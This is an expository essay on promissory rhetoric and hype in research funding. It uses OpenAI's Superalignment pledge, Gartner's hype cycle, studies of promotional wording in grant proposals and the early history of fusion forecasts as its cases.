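# Promises, hype and research funding, from fusion power to AI alignment

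## What are promissory rhetoric and hype cycles?

Promissory rhetoric is public talk about what research will deliver. Researchers and their backers use it partly to win money, staff or permission for the work. It is most common in fields that need large sums long before they have anything to show, such as fusion power, gene therapy and nanotechnology, and in recent years it has become common in artificial intelligence (AI). The hype cycle is a curve that a consultancy drew in the 1990s to show how expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse and then partly recover. Sociologists study promissory rhetoric because it affects what researchers work on, while companies use the hype cycle to decide when to buy a new technology.

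### A promise and its four elements

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a new research team whose goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. The method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a superhuman model writing a billion lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check. Superalignment, a term that OpenAI introduced according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the alignment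 of AI systems much more capable than their human supervisors. OpenAI planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then to use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

The announcement contains the four elements that make it possible to test a dated promise:

- **The result.** OpenAI undertook to work on the "core technical challenges". This is narrower than the opening lines of the same page, where the company wrote of solving "this problem" as a whole.
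- **The date.** Four years from the announcement is July 2027, which has not yet come.
- **The conditions.** These usually concern money. Here they took the form of computing power ("compute"), and OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of what it had secured to date.
- **The judge.** In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that a solution includes evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety community".

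Under the footnote, a community outside OpenAI judges whether the goal has been met, so the company cannot meet it simply by announcing success. The footnote doesn't specify who belongs to that community or how many of its members have to agree.

A promise that lacks one of these elements is harder to hold anyone to. If nobody has stated the conditions, a team that received half its budget can argue indefinitely with its funder about whose fault the delay was. If there is no date, the promise never falls due. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for undated claims that a technology will transform civilization, which nobody can check now and which can therefore hold attention and investment for a long time. The paper criticizes the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human intellectual tasks,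 but the distinction between dated and undated promises is useful even to readers who disagree with it about that technology. OpenAI's four-year goal is ambitious, but it has a date, so people can ask about it when the four years are up.

### Forecasts, goals, pledges and hype

OpenAI made three kinds of statement about the future on that one page, and each can go wrong in its own way.

OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". This is a forecast, a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen, with no undertaking to bring it about. A forecaster can be wrong without letting anybody down. (With a verb as loose as "could", it is difficult even to be wrong.)

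The four-year target is a dated goal, a result that a team says it will try to reach by a set time. The team controls its own effort, but not whether the problem can be solved in four years.

The 20% of compute is a resource pledge, a commitment to supply money, staff or computing power. OpenAI could keep or break this pledge whatever the research found, because the company decides how to allocate its own computers. In May 2024, days after OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%. One of them added that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. The announcement's wording ("over the next four years") fits more than one of these readings, though OpenAI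 could have specified the calculation in a sentence.

Any of these statements may be hype, meaning that it claims more about a result or prospect than the evidence supports. *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (Intemann 2022) gives the example of a Stanford trial of stem cells in stroke patients, which the Washington Post reported in June 2016 under a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again. The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and the investigators had designed it to test safety, not whether the treatment worked. Six of the patients suffered serious adverse effects. The article mentioned the trial's size and purpose, and the lead investigator warned against overselling the results, though he also told the reporter about a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. Intemann concludes that the study was probably adequate for its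 modest purpose and that the fault lay in how the researchers and the journalist presented it.

#### Why a sincere promise can be hype

The stem-cell story can count as hype even if nobody in it intended to deceive anyone. Intemann defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of benefits. On her account, an exaggeration is inappropriate if it obscures risks or invites inferences that the evidence does not warrant, whatever the speaker believes. She makes the same point about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that several heads of state recommended for COVID-19 in 2020 based on small studies, including two non-randomized studies with fewer than forty patients each. The leaders may well have thought that hope was justified when doctors had no proven treatment. Even so, patients with lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, who needed the drug, faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to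 join trials of other treatments.

Research cannot do without some exaggeration, at least in a weak sense, because every scientific generalization goes beyond the data behind it, and funders want to hear about prospects as well as past results. Intemann therefore argues that whether a claim is hype depends on two value judgments, namely what the particular audience most needs from the communication and how much evidence is enough, given the harm of being wrong. Experts who review a grant proposal can discount its enthusiasm, so a bold claim may be acceptable there but hype in a press release. This seems right, but it makes hype hard to measure, because counting optimistic words in news stories is not enough to identify it, and two careful readers may disagree about the same sentence.

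Intemann uses a separate term, alarmism, for inappropriate exaggeration of risks. OpenAI's announcement could be accused of both hype and alarmism, since it combines optimism about solving the problem with a warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

Promises are also harder to check than reports of finished work. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* points out that a scientific claim concerns research already done, whereas an audience has to believe a promise before it has received anything. Listeners rely on indirect signs, such as how urgent the problem looks, what the speaker has achieved before and whether specialists support the promise. OpenAI supplied several of these when it described a danger that might arrive within the decade, put its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike in charge, and cited promising preliminary experiments.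 None of this is evidence that four years would be enough, and OpenAI did not present it as proof.

#### Why a missed goal need not be a broken promise

OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Someone who promises to try, and does try, has kept their word even if they fail. Whether a missed date also breaks a promise depends on what the speaker promised and whether the conditions held. If a laboratory receives half the money it asked for and finishes five years late, the funder has little reason to complain of a broken promise. A laboratory that received everything it asked for and then moved its staff to other work would have much less of an excuse.

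### The hype-cycle curve

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner, drew the hype cycle curve in 1995. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, her colleague Mark Raskino said she had noticed that interest in a new technology and media coverage of it tended to rise, fall away and then reappear a year or two later.

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, plot a technology's visibility on the vertical axis against its maturity on the horizontal one. They divide the curve into five phases:

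| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist. |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Start-ups crowd in. Problems with the first products become visible and bad press begins. |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Some early trials fail publicly, media interest wanes and suppliers merge or go out of business. |
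| Slope of Enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products appear, and users learn what the technology is good for. Adoption often starts well below 5% of the possible market. |
| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, at roughly 30% of the target audience. |

Gartner now calls the first phase the Innovation Trigger. Raskino said that he and his colleagues came to see visibility as a symptom and renamed the vertical axis "expectations", meaning people's belief in the technology's future value.

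The curve's first hump is a wave of excitement, which Linden and Fenn attribute mainly to the media, and its later rise comes from better performance and growing use. They expected most technologies to follow the pattern because they saw people, not the technology, as the constant factor. They also allowed for exceptions. Text messaging reached wide use with little fanfare and skipped the peak and trough, while "phoenix" technologies go through the cycle repeatedly, and their 2003 examples included artificial intelligence. Technologies normally took five to eight years to pass through the cycle, and slow ones took a decade or two. According to Raskino, about 40% of the innovations that Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau.

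Gartner made the curve for corporate customers deciding whether to invest in a technology. Linden and Fenn advised that a company should not invest in a technology merely because others are excited about it, nor ignore one merely because it has disappointed them. Analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, and Raskino said they look at stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries, among other things. The curve suits products that companies can buy, but a research programme with nothing to sell has no adoption figures, so anyone who applies the curve to fusion or alignment can plot little more than the rise and fall of attention. Scholars have also questioned whether technologies follow the curve at all, and Belsunces Gonçalves cites critics who find it inaccurate and too simple.

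### Where the sociology of expectations came from

Gartner's clients want to know when a technology will be ready. A group of European scholars studies how shared beliefs about a technology's future shape what people fund and build in the meantime. Their field is called the sociology of expectations.

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), an early and influential doctoral thesis from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, examines how statements about the future protect certain research activities and even make them obligatory. It covers three cases of increasing size: a single research project at the chemical company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology as a field, and the international race to develop high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and shielded the project. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements, because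 once enough people accept that something will be possible, someone becomes responsible for making it possible.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, connect the interest at that time with a "strategic turn" in the last decades of the twentieth century, when many governments adopted explicit research and innovation policies and changed how they funded science. Researchers increasingly had to deal with officials and companies outside their speciality, who had to decide how to respond to many competing promises.

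In 2002 scholars working on these questions set up the Expectations Network, which drew on innovation studies, economics and sociology. In describing its purpose, the network remarked that early hypes often turn out "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". But the programme for its June 2003 workshop in Utrecht still listed as a question whether cycles of hype and disappointment are a general phenomenon.

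Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the change of approach as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. Their main case was the transplant of animal organs into people. They asked researchers, policy specialists and members of the public what they had once expected of it and how those memories affected what they expected now. They did not try to predict whether the transplants would succeed. They also use van Lente's idea that a technological promise works as "a tacit contractual language". This complicates the distinction between a missed goal and a broken promise, because a scientist may have undertaken only to try, while the people who paid for the work, or who changed their own plans, understood the promise as something closer to a contract.

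By July 2006 the field had a collective statement in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial in Technology Analysis and Strategic Management. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarizes its concern as how promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. If that is right, it is a mistake to judge a promise only by its accuracy, as if it were just a prediction, because the speaker is also trying to change the outcome. But Brown and Michael stress that describing a future does not bring it about, and that many futures imagined in the past failed to arrive.

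Researchers have since applied these ideas to AI companies. Barkett compares essays that the chief executives of two rival AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published in the autumn of 2024. He finds that both executives present transformative AI as nearly inevitable and firms like theirs as indispensable to making it go well. He says that a close reading cannot establish whether the audience believed them.

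## How does a promise bring in research money?

A promise can bring in money even from people who only half believe it. Once researchers, companies and officials are all discussing a technology's prospects, a ministry that ignores it may have to explain why, and a company that stays out has to wonder whether its rivals know something it doesn't. Van Lente and Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of science and technology, published a description of this process in 1998. One of their examples was membrane technology, the middle case in Van Lente's thesis.

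### From promise to requirement

Membranes are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. Hospitals use them to clean the blood of kidney patients, desalination plants use them to remove salt from seawater, and chemical companies use them to separate gases. The people behind these uses came from different industries and disciplines and had no strong reason to see themselves as one field. "Membrane technology" gave them a common name. It was an umbrella term, as nanotechnology would be later, and it allowed a speaker to make one promise on behalf of all of them. From there the account runs in five steps:

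1. Somebody voices the promise. At this stage it is general, for example that membranes will make industrial separation cheaper and cleaner.
2. Other people have to take a position on it. A chemical company may invest, wait or decide that membranes are a distraction, but it cannot easily go on having no view. Even a critic who argues against membrane technology treats it as a single thing that might succeed or fail.
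3. An agenda forms. Researchers and companies turn the general promise into specific problems, such as how to make membranes that clog less quickly or survive higher temperatures. A chemist who has worked on one of these problems for years can now present the work as part of something larger.
4. Funders grant protected space, meaning money and time before there are results. The Dutch government did this for membranes in the 1980s with a national research programme. Inside such a programme, a new membrane does not have to beat established methods such as distillation in its first year.
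5. The promise comes back as a requirement. The researchers received the money because membranes were going to improve, so they now have to improve them, and the funder can measure their progress against the agenda. If results fall short, promoters may revise the promise, and the cycle starts again.

Van Lente argued that this conversion happens at "different, yet interconnected levels". Someone defending a single project inside a company can point to the growth of the whole field, and the field's advocates can appeal to a general belief in technological progress. Brown and Michael, summarizing his argument, compare that belief with justice, freedom and democracy, which people cherish without agreeing on a definition. Officials find it hard to oppose progress, so even a vague promise has some force.

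Promoters are bound by the requirement too. Brown (2003) writes in *Hope Against Hype* that expectations create "mutually binding obligations" among innovators, investors, consumers and regulators. He thinks promoters almost have to exaggerate at the start, because a modest promise would not attract enough allies. Drawing on van Lente, he adds that they have to sound more confident as the technical problems get worse, since any sign of doubt could drive backers away. Eventually they can't keep this up, and support may collapse suddenly.

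The account explains persuasively how a promise could attract money, but it can't show how often one does, because AKZO's project, membranes and high-definition television all won attention and resources. Many researchers must have made promises that nobody took up, and no field grew out of those promises for historians to study.

### Who believes a promise?

Most funders have heard promises before, but Brown and Michael's interviews about animal-to-human transplants suggest that this doesn't simply lead them to discount new ones. In the early 1990s researchers believed that genetically modified pigs would solve hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, almost everyone agreed that this optimism had been a mistake, because solving hyperacute rejection would still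 leave other immune barriers.

The interviewees disagreed about what the mistake meant for embryonic stem cells, which were then the new hope. A kidney surgeon who had worked on animal transplants thought stem cells would "move quite quickly". He saw no reason to expect the same obstacles, since putting a pig's kidney into a human was "an unnatural thing to do" and using human cells was not. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls". He blamed the pressure to raise money, which was the same for scientists in both fields.

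People can remember a failed promise and still draw no general lesson from it. If they blame the particular technology, they won't hold the failure against the next field, which may even benefit. For example, the chair of a British kidney patients' organization said that patients thought stem-cell research had overtaken animal transplants. But if people blame the way scientists raise money, they will discount the next promise as well.

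Brown and Michael also warn against treating "early hope, later obstruction" as a law of development. People who use this story often take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, then explain the high expectations by its youth. That argument is circular, and anyone who places a technology on a hype curve by how people talk about it risks making the same mistake.

#### The certainty trough

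Brown and Michael borrow the "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie to explain who doubts and who believes. The trough is the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research. Uncertainty is high among the people doing the experiments, who have seen how many things can go wrong, and among outsiders and competitors, who may object on moral or commercial grounds. People who use the research without producing it are in between, and they tend to be the most certain.

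The trough fits the stem-cell answers fairly well. The Roslin researcher was close to the laboratory work and cautious, while the surgeon, a potential user, was hopeful. Brown and Michael add that the trough can narrow with time, as it did for animal transplants, where fewer people felt certain after a decade of disappointing results.

Brown and Michael found this pattern in what they call a "small fieldwork snapshot". An obvious objection is that scientists, whom the model puts among the doubters, are often their own field's loudest promoters. Brown and Michael reply that a scientist has doubts as a researcher, but becomes a user of her own results and speaks with certainty when she acts as an entrepreneur raising money. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because scientists who doubt and scientists who promote both fit it.

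If the trough is real, it matters for research funding because many people who control budgets are in it. A ministry official or an investor reads the successful results and rarely hears about the failed experiments. Specialist reviewers are closer to the work and should be harder to impress, but they may compete with the applicant or benefit if the whole field grows.

### Two teams and one grant

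A simple example can show when exaggeration helps a team win funding. Suppose two equally good teams, A and B, apply for a single grant of £10 million. Each privately expects to need ten years. The funder cannot check their estimates, so it chooses the team that names the earlier date and tosses a coin if the dates are the same. Each team can write "ten years", its honest estimate, or "five years".

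If team B is honest, team A has an even chance of winning the £10 million grant by being honest too, which is worth £5 million on average. If A writes "five years" instead, it is certain to win. If B exaggerates, A gets nothing by being honest but has an even chance if it exaggerates too. Exaggerating is therefore worth an extra £5 million on average to A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both write "five years", and the funder tosses a coin, as it would have done if both had told the truth.

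This harms the funder but not the teams. The funder now expects a result in half the time the work will take, and it might have preferred to spend the money elsewhere. The harm is greater if the teams are not equally good. If B really could finish in five years, A's exaggeration would take the grant from the faster team half of the time.

#### Checking the date later

Suppose instead that the funder pays £4 million at the start and the remaining £6 million only if the winner delivers by its own stated date. Assume for now that an honest team delivers in ten years.

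| Team A writes | Team B writes | A's average income if nobody checks | A's average income with £6 million held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Ten years | £5 million | £5 million |
| Five years | Ten years | £10 million | £4 million |
| Ten years | Five years | £0 | £0 |
| Five years | Five years | £5 million | £2 million |

A team with an honest rival now gets £4 million if it exaggerates and £5 million if it is honest. If the rival exaggerates, the team still does better by exaggerating too, because it gets £2 million instead of nothing. So whether both teams are honest or both exaggerate, neither gains by changing alone. A funder that brings in this rule where everyone already exaggerates may see no improvement.

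More generally, a team gains by exaggerating, whatever its rival does, if it expects that winning and then missing its date would lose it less than £5 million. It never gains if that expected loss is more than £10 million. Between those figures, the answer depends on what the rival does. The checking also has to be reliable. If the funder notices only half of all missed dates, holding back £6 million creates an expected loss of just £3 million, and everyone exaggerates again.

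Penalties also hit honest teams that have bad luck. If half of all honest ten-year estimates are too short, the loss needed to deter a team from exaggerating when its rival is honest rises from £5 million to about £6.7 million. And a laboratory that must buy its equipment in the first year can't wait ten years for most of its money.

#### Meeting the same funder again

Repeated competitions can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the funder pays the whole £10 million at the start, but holds a new competition every five years and permanently excludes any team that misses a date. A team that exaggerates against an honest rival collects £10 million once and then nothing. Two honest teams each average £5 million a round for as long as the competitions continue.

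If *p* is the probability, after each round, that there will be another, honesty is worth a total of 5/(1 − *p*) million pounds, ignoring interest, which is more than £10 million when *p* is above one half. Honesty is worth £25 million when *p* is 0.8 but only £6.25 million when *p* is 0.2, so in the second case the team does better to exaggerate and leave. The threshold is the same if the rival exaggerates, because an honest team that loses this round will face no competition once the funder has excluded its rival.

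This works only if the team expects to come back and the funder remembers, and neither is certain. Brown and Michael describe entrepreneurs who profit from an early rise in share value and move to a newer field when expectations fall, leaving investors, patients and public policy makers to deal with the long-term failure. They conclude that little limits how far such promoters will exaggerate. An applicant who depends on one agency for a whole career has more reason to be careful.

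Experienced funders may double every time estimate they read. This protects them against the usual exaggeration, but they then read an honest "ten years" as twenty, and the honest team still loses out unless it can offer interim results that an outsider can check.

### Does promising more win more?

If the example is right, applicants will exaggerate when nobody checks. The best available data on real grant applications cover adjectives rather than promised dates, so they test this only indirectly.

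#### The rise of promotional words

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects funded between 1985 and 2020 by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed, and then a linguist and a biomedical researcher read examples of each in context. The two considered a use promotional if a writer could delete the adjective or replace it with a neutral one without changing the information in the sentence, and they counted an adjective as hype if more than 30% of its uses were promotional. The final list had 139 adjectives, including "novel", "crucial", "groundbreaking" and "unmet".

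Between 1985 and 2020, 130 adjectives on a list of promotional terms became more common in grant abstracts. The share of abstracts containing at least one term from the list rose from 72% to 97%, and "novel" had the largest absolute increase. Adjectives as a whole were no more frequent in 2020 than in 1985, and even "important" and "major", which are on the list, became less common. Applicants therefore seem to have been choosing stronger adjectives, not simply using more of them.

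Millar and colleagues report that use of the 130 adjectives rose by 1,378% on average. This figure averages the percentage increase of each adjective, so rare ones dominate it. For example, "sustainable" appeared once in 1985 and increased by more than 25,000%. But *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds that the total use of promotional words roughly doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words.

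The NIH may have encouraged promotional language in grant applications. Millar and colleagues point out that the agency tells applicants that reviewers will score "significance" and "innovation", so applicants who call their projects significant and innovative are responding to the stated criteria. The language may also have spread to journal papers. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found that 133 of the 139 promotional adjectives also became more common in 2,394,480 journal abstracts reporting NIH-funded research. They suggest that choices made in the grant application partly shape the wording of papers. However, competition for jobs and journal space could have driven both trends.

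We can't tell from this whether these words help applicants win funding, because the NIH archive contains only successful applications. Millar and colleagues say their study provides no evidence on that question.

#### Funded and rejected applications

Peng and colleagues studied rejected applications as well as funded ones. They obtained the full text of 13,520 proposals submitted between 2015 and 2022 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They also included 2,649 NIH proposals and 561 US National Science Foundation proposals, all from one leading American research university. For each proposal, they calculated the percentage of words on Millar's list. They estimated how this percentage was related to funding success, after adjusting for the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants, the amount requested, the readability of the text and other factors.

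In the Danish data, an increase of one percentage point in the share of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding. The estimated chance of success rose from 11% for the least promotional proposals to 21% for the most promotional. The American data gave a similar result, though with fewer proposals and less certainty.

One percentage point is a big difference, however. The typical proposal contained about 1% promotional words, so adding a point would double them, from about 29 words to 57 in a Danish proposal of average length. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts the standard deviation, a measure of how much proposals usually differ, at about 0.4 points. For a difference of that size, the Danish estimate implies odds about 16% higher, which would raise a proposal's chance of funding from 17%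 to roughly 19%.

Qiu and colleagues analysed only medical proposals, 9,096 to the Danish foundation and 2,439 to the NIH. They found 47% and 51% higher odds per percentage point. This is not an independent confirmation, since it comes from largely the same team with overlapping data. (Their introduction also gives the growth in promotional words since 1985 as over 1,300%, which is Millar's average across adjectives and not the growth in total use.)

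On average, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded Danish proposals and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length. For NIH proposals, the figures were 0.93% and 0.89%, a difference of three to four words in a much longer document. The odds ratios look larger because they describe a difference of a full percentage point, and few proposals differ by that much. The applicant's earlier publications and grants accounted for most of what the statistical model could explain.

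Qiu and colleagues also found that the youngest applicants used the words about 50% more than the oldest, men used them slightly more than women, and those asking for the most money used them more than those asking for the least.

#### Why this does not prove that the words won the money

Peng and colleagues adjusted for many factors, but they could not adjust for the quality of each project. A strong team with an exciting idea may have more reason to write "unprecedented", and reviewers may fund the project because of the idea. The team may also have had more time to write, or help from a grants office that knows the current style. Any of these would produce the same correlation even if reviewers ignored adjectives.

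In the paper, proposals with more promotional words also scored higher on a measure of novelty based on unusual combinations among the works a proposal cites. This fits the view that the words carry real information. But the novelty score had no significant relationship with funding. If reviewers rewarded promotional words because they correctly signalled new ideas, one would expect them to reward the new ideas too.

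Funded projects with more promotional wording in their applications tended to lead to papers in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles. Peng and colleagues treat this as a sign of scientific impact, but it could equally be that people who write persuasively for grant reviewers also write persuasively for journal editors.

The study also includes an experiment on how promotional words affect a proposal's tone. Peng and colleagues replaced these words with neutral synonyms, for instance "unique" with "specific", and used a language model to estimate how positive the text sounded before and after. As might be expected, replacing every promotional word made most proposals sound less positive, with positive sentiment falling in more than 88% of the National Science Foundation proposals and 92% of the NIH ones. The experiment doesn't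 show that promotional words cause proposals to be funded, because no reviewer read the altered versions or decided whether to fund them.

The Danish data give a further reason to doubt that positive tone is the explanation. When Peng and colleagues analyzed tone and promotional words together, only the words still predicted funding, and they conclude that the words are the better predictor. This result also suggests that the words may work through something other than the quality the experiment measured, or may just accompany good proposals.

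A convincing test would randomly assign reviewers proposals that differ only in wording, then compare their decisions. Qiu and colleagues call for causal studies of this kind. Until someone runs one, we can say only that promotional wording goes with a modestly higher chance of funding, and may or may not cause it. Promotional wording is also different from a promise to deliver something by a certain date. The list includes "careful", "senior" and "international", none of which commits an applicant to deliver anything.

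#### Proposals written with AI

Chatbots have since made polished wording easy to produce. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, a study by Yifan Qian, Dashun Wang and colleagues found that proposals relying more heavily on AI were more likely to win NIH funding. They were also more likely to lead to published papers, but few of those papers became influential. The researchers worry that more generic ideas will get funded in place of unusual ones. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Qian says language models are "already reshaping" how people present and judge scientific ideas in the federal funding system.

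This too is a correlation, and applicants who use AI heavily may differ from others in ways that matter to reviewers. It is still relevant to whether reviewers can judge a team by its writing style. If they once took fluent, confident prose as a sign of a capable team, that sign will become less reliable as every applicant learns to produce such prose in minutes.

#### What applicants say about their own promises

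Counting words can't show whether applicants believe what they write. Chubb and Watermeyer, in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, studied the impact statements in British and Australian funding proposals, where applicants explain what good their research will do outside universities. These statements are closer to promises than adjectives are, because applicants have to describe benefits that do not yet exist.

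Academics told Chubb and Watermeyer that they felt pressure to embellish claims about the impact of their research to compete for funding. Chubb and Watermeyer call this "impact sensationalism", which is also the title of their 2016 blog post. Jennifer Chubb's doctoral thesis on the UK and Australia, *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, draws on interviews with 51 mid-career or senior academics.

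In the interviews, applicants give a motive in their own words, something the statistics lack. They exaggerate because they think their rivals will, as the two-team example predicts. But the interviews can't show that the exaggerated statements won funding, because reviewers could have ignored them even if every applicant exaggerated. Interviews with about fifty academics also can't establish how common the practice is.

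### Starting a field and misdirecting money

There is a good case that research needs such promises, because some fields can't begin unless several parties commit at once. Suppose a laboratory, a manufacturer and a ministry would each gain £2 million if all three took part, but any one of them would lose £1 million if it committed without the others. Each should join only if it estimates the chance that both others will join at more than one in three. If all of them estimate it at one in five, none will join, even though all three would gain if they did. A confident public promise that raises the estimate to one in two is enough to start the field, even without new experimental results.

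Something like this may have happened with membranes, where a shared name and agenda gave companies and government a reason to expect each other's support. Brown, who is critical of hype, accepts that projecting a future is "indispensably central" to how technologies take shape. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask promoters for strict accuracy at the start, because nobody has the evidence yet and the promise helps raise the money to gather it.

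The calculation assumes that the technology works once everyone has joined. If it does not, the same promise leads all three parties to lose. They cannot tell the two cases apart this way, because each is judging what the others will do, and their confidence in one another is weak evidence of whether a pig's kidney will survive in a human body.

Brown's examples of misdirected resources come mostly from biotechnology. In Iceland, many people invested their savings in DeCode, a company with commercial rights to research on the population's genes, after hearing a good deal about how genetically special the country was. By 2002 the shares had lost more than 90% of their value. In Britain, the drug company Novartis financed animal-transplant research at a company called Imutran. Novartis withdrew almost overnight as leaked reports alleged that negative findings had been concealed. Regulators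 had permitted some of the most severe primate experiments that British law allowed, partly because they expected large benefits for patients. One member of the regulatory body later said that people had "grossly overestimated" those benefits.

Expectations also affected who sat on the committee overseeing animal transplants. A British regulator told Brown and Michael that it had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone had expected the transplants to be whole organs. The committee was therefore less well equipped to judge another possible use, treating brain diseases with animal cells.

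A failed investment doesn't by itself prove that someone misdirected money. Novartis may have known that the odds were poor and judged the market for transplant organs large enough to justify the risk. To show misdirection, we would need to know what the company believed when it invested and what else it could have done with the money, and Brown's account doesn't establish either. The allegation of concealed results is more serious than the failure, because an investor can accept long odds only if it knows roughly what they are.

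## Was fusion power late because it was overpromised or because it was underfunded?

Scientists have been forecasting fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Many fusion researchers say this is because governments never funded the work that the forecast dates depended on. The United States did not fund that work, but underfunding can't be the whole explanation, because several large machines that governments did fund also missed their targets, some by a decade or more.

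### Energy gain and electricity

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so a reactor has to heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The reactor also has to keep the plasma dense enough for long enough that many nuclei fuse. A tokamak, the most successful kind of magnetic machine, uses magnetic fields to hold a low-density plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Laser machines crush a tiny fuel pellet so quickly that some of it fuses before it flies apart.

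Physicists measure energy gain by *Q*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel to heat it. At *Q* = 1, or scientific breakeven, the two are equal. About a fifth of the energy from deuterium and tritium stays in the plasma and helps to heat it, so above *Q* = 5 fusion supplies more than half of the heating, and physicists speak of a burning plasma. At ignition the plasma needs no outside heating at all. (Laser researchers use "ignition" more loosely, for a shot that releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered.)

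A fusion plant can reach *Q* = 1, where fusion releases as much power as the heating systems put into the plasma, and still use more electricity than it makes. Suppose its heating systems turn half of the electricity they draw into heat in the plasma, and its turbines turn 40% of the heat that comes out into electricity. Putting 50 megawatts of heat into the plasma then takes 100 megawatts of electricity. At *Q* = 1 the plasma gives off 100 megawatts of heat, half of it from fusion, and the turbines make 40 megawatts of electricity from it, 60 less than the heating used. The plant makes enough electricity to run its heating only at *Q* = 4, and it needs more for its magnets and pumps. A commercial plant must also make its own tritium, survive years of radiation damage and sell power at a competitive price. Many arguments about whether somebody kept a fusion promise depend on which of these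 things they promised.

### The forecasts of the 1950s

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in August 1955. The International Atomic Energy Agency's booklet *Celebrating fifty years of fusion* (2008) reprints his forecast that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported this as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative.

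The two versions have to be judged by very different tests. In a speech published by the IAEA (2008), the speaker argued that Bhabha had been right "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks had confined a plasma at roughly 12 million degrees and produced neutrons. That seems generous, since Bhabha had also told the conference that the method, once found, would solve the world's energy problem forever, and his listeners could reasonably have expected more than these experimental results. Still, he made a forecast and did not promise to build anything.

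Physicists had reason to be optimistic about fusion, since they had needed only four years to get from the discovery of nuclear fission to a working reactor. According to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible, and to have something like a prototype reactor within a decade. He assumed that the work would stop if the plasma proved hard to confine. Confinement did prove hard, but the work continued, and US spending rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958.

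The best-known embarrassment of the period was a misread result. In August 1957 physicists at Harwell in England saw large numbers of neutrons coming from ZETA, then the largest fusion machine in the world. Fusion in deuterium should produce neutrons. ITER's *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy* (2018) describes the press conference of 24 January 1958, where John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, told 400 journalists in a careful statement that nobody had proved that the neutrons came from fusion of the hot plasma. When the journalists pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that they did, and the next morning's papers announced a British sun. Spitzer had already pointed out that the figures did not fit the theory. Less than four months later Harwell acknowledged that instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons.

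By September 1958 Cockcroft was much more cautious. He told the second Geneva conference that breakeven might well take ten years, and that learning whether an economic power station was feasible would probably take at least another ten.

These early hopes failed because plasmas leaked out of every machine faster than theory predicted. Lack of money does not explain the failure, since budgets were growing quickly. IFP reports that in the mid-1960s physicists still did not know whether they could confine a plasma long enough to produce useful power.

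### The plan that tied dates to money

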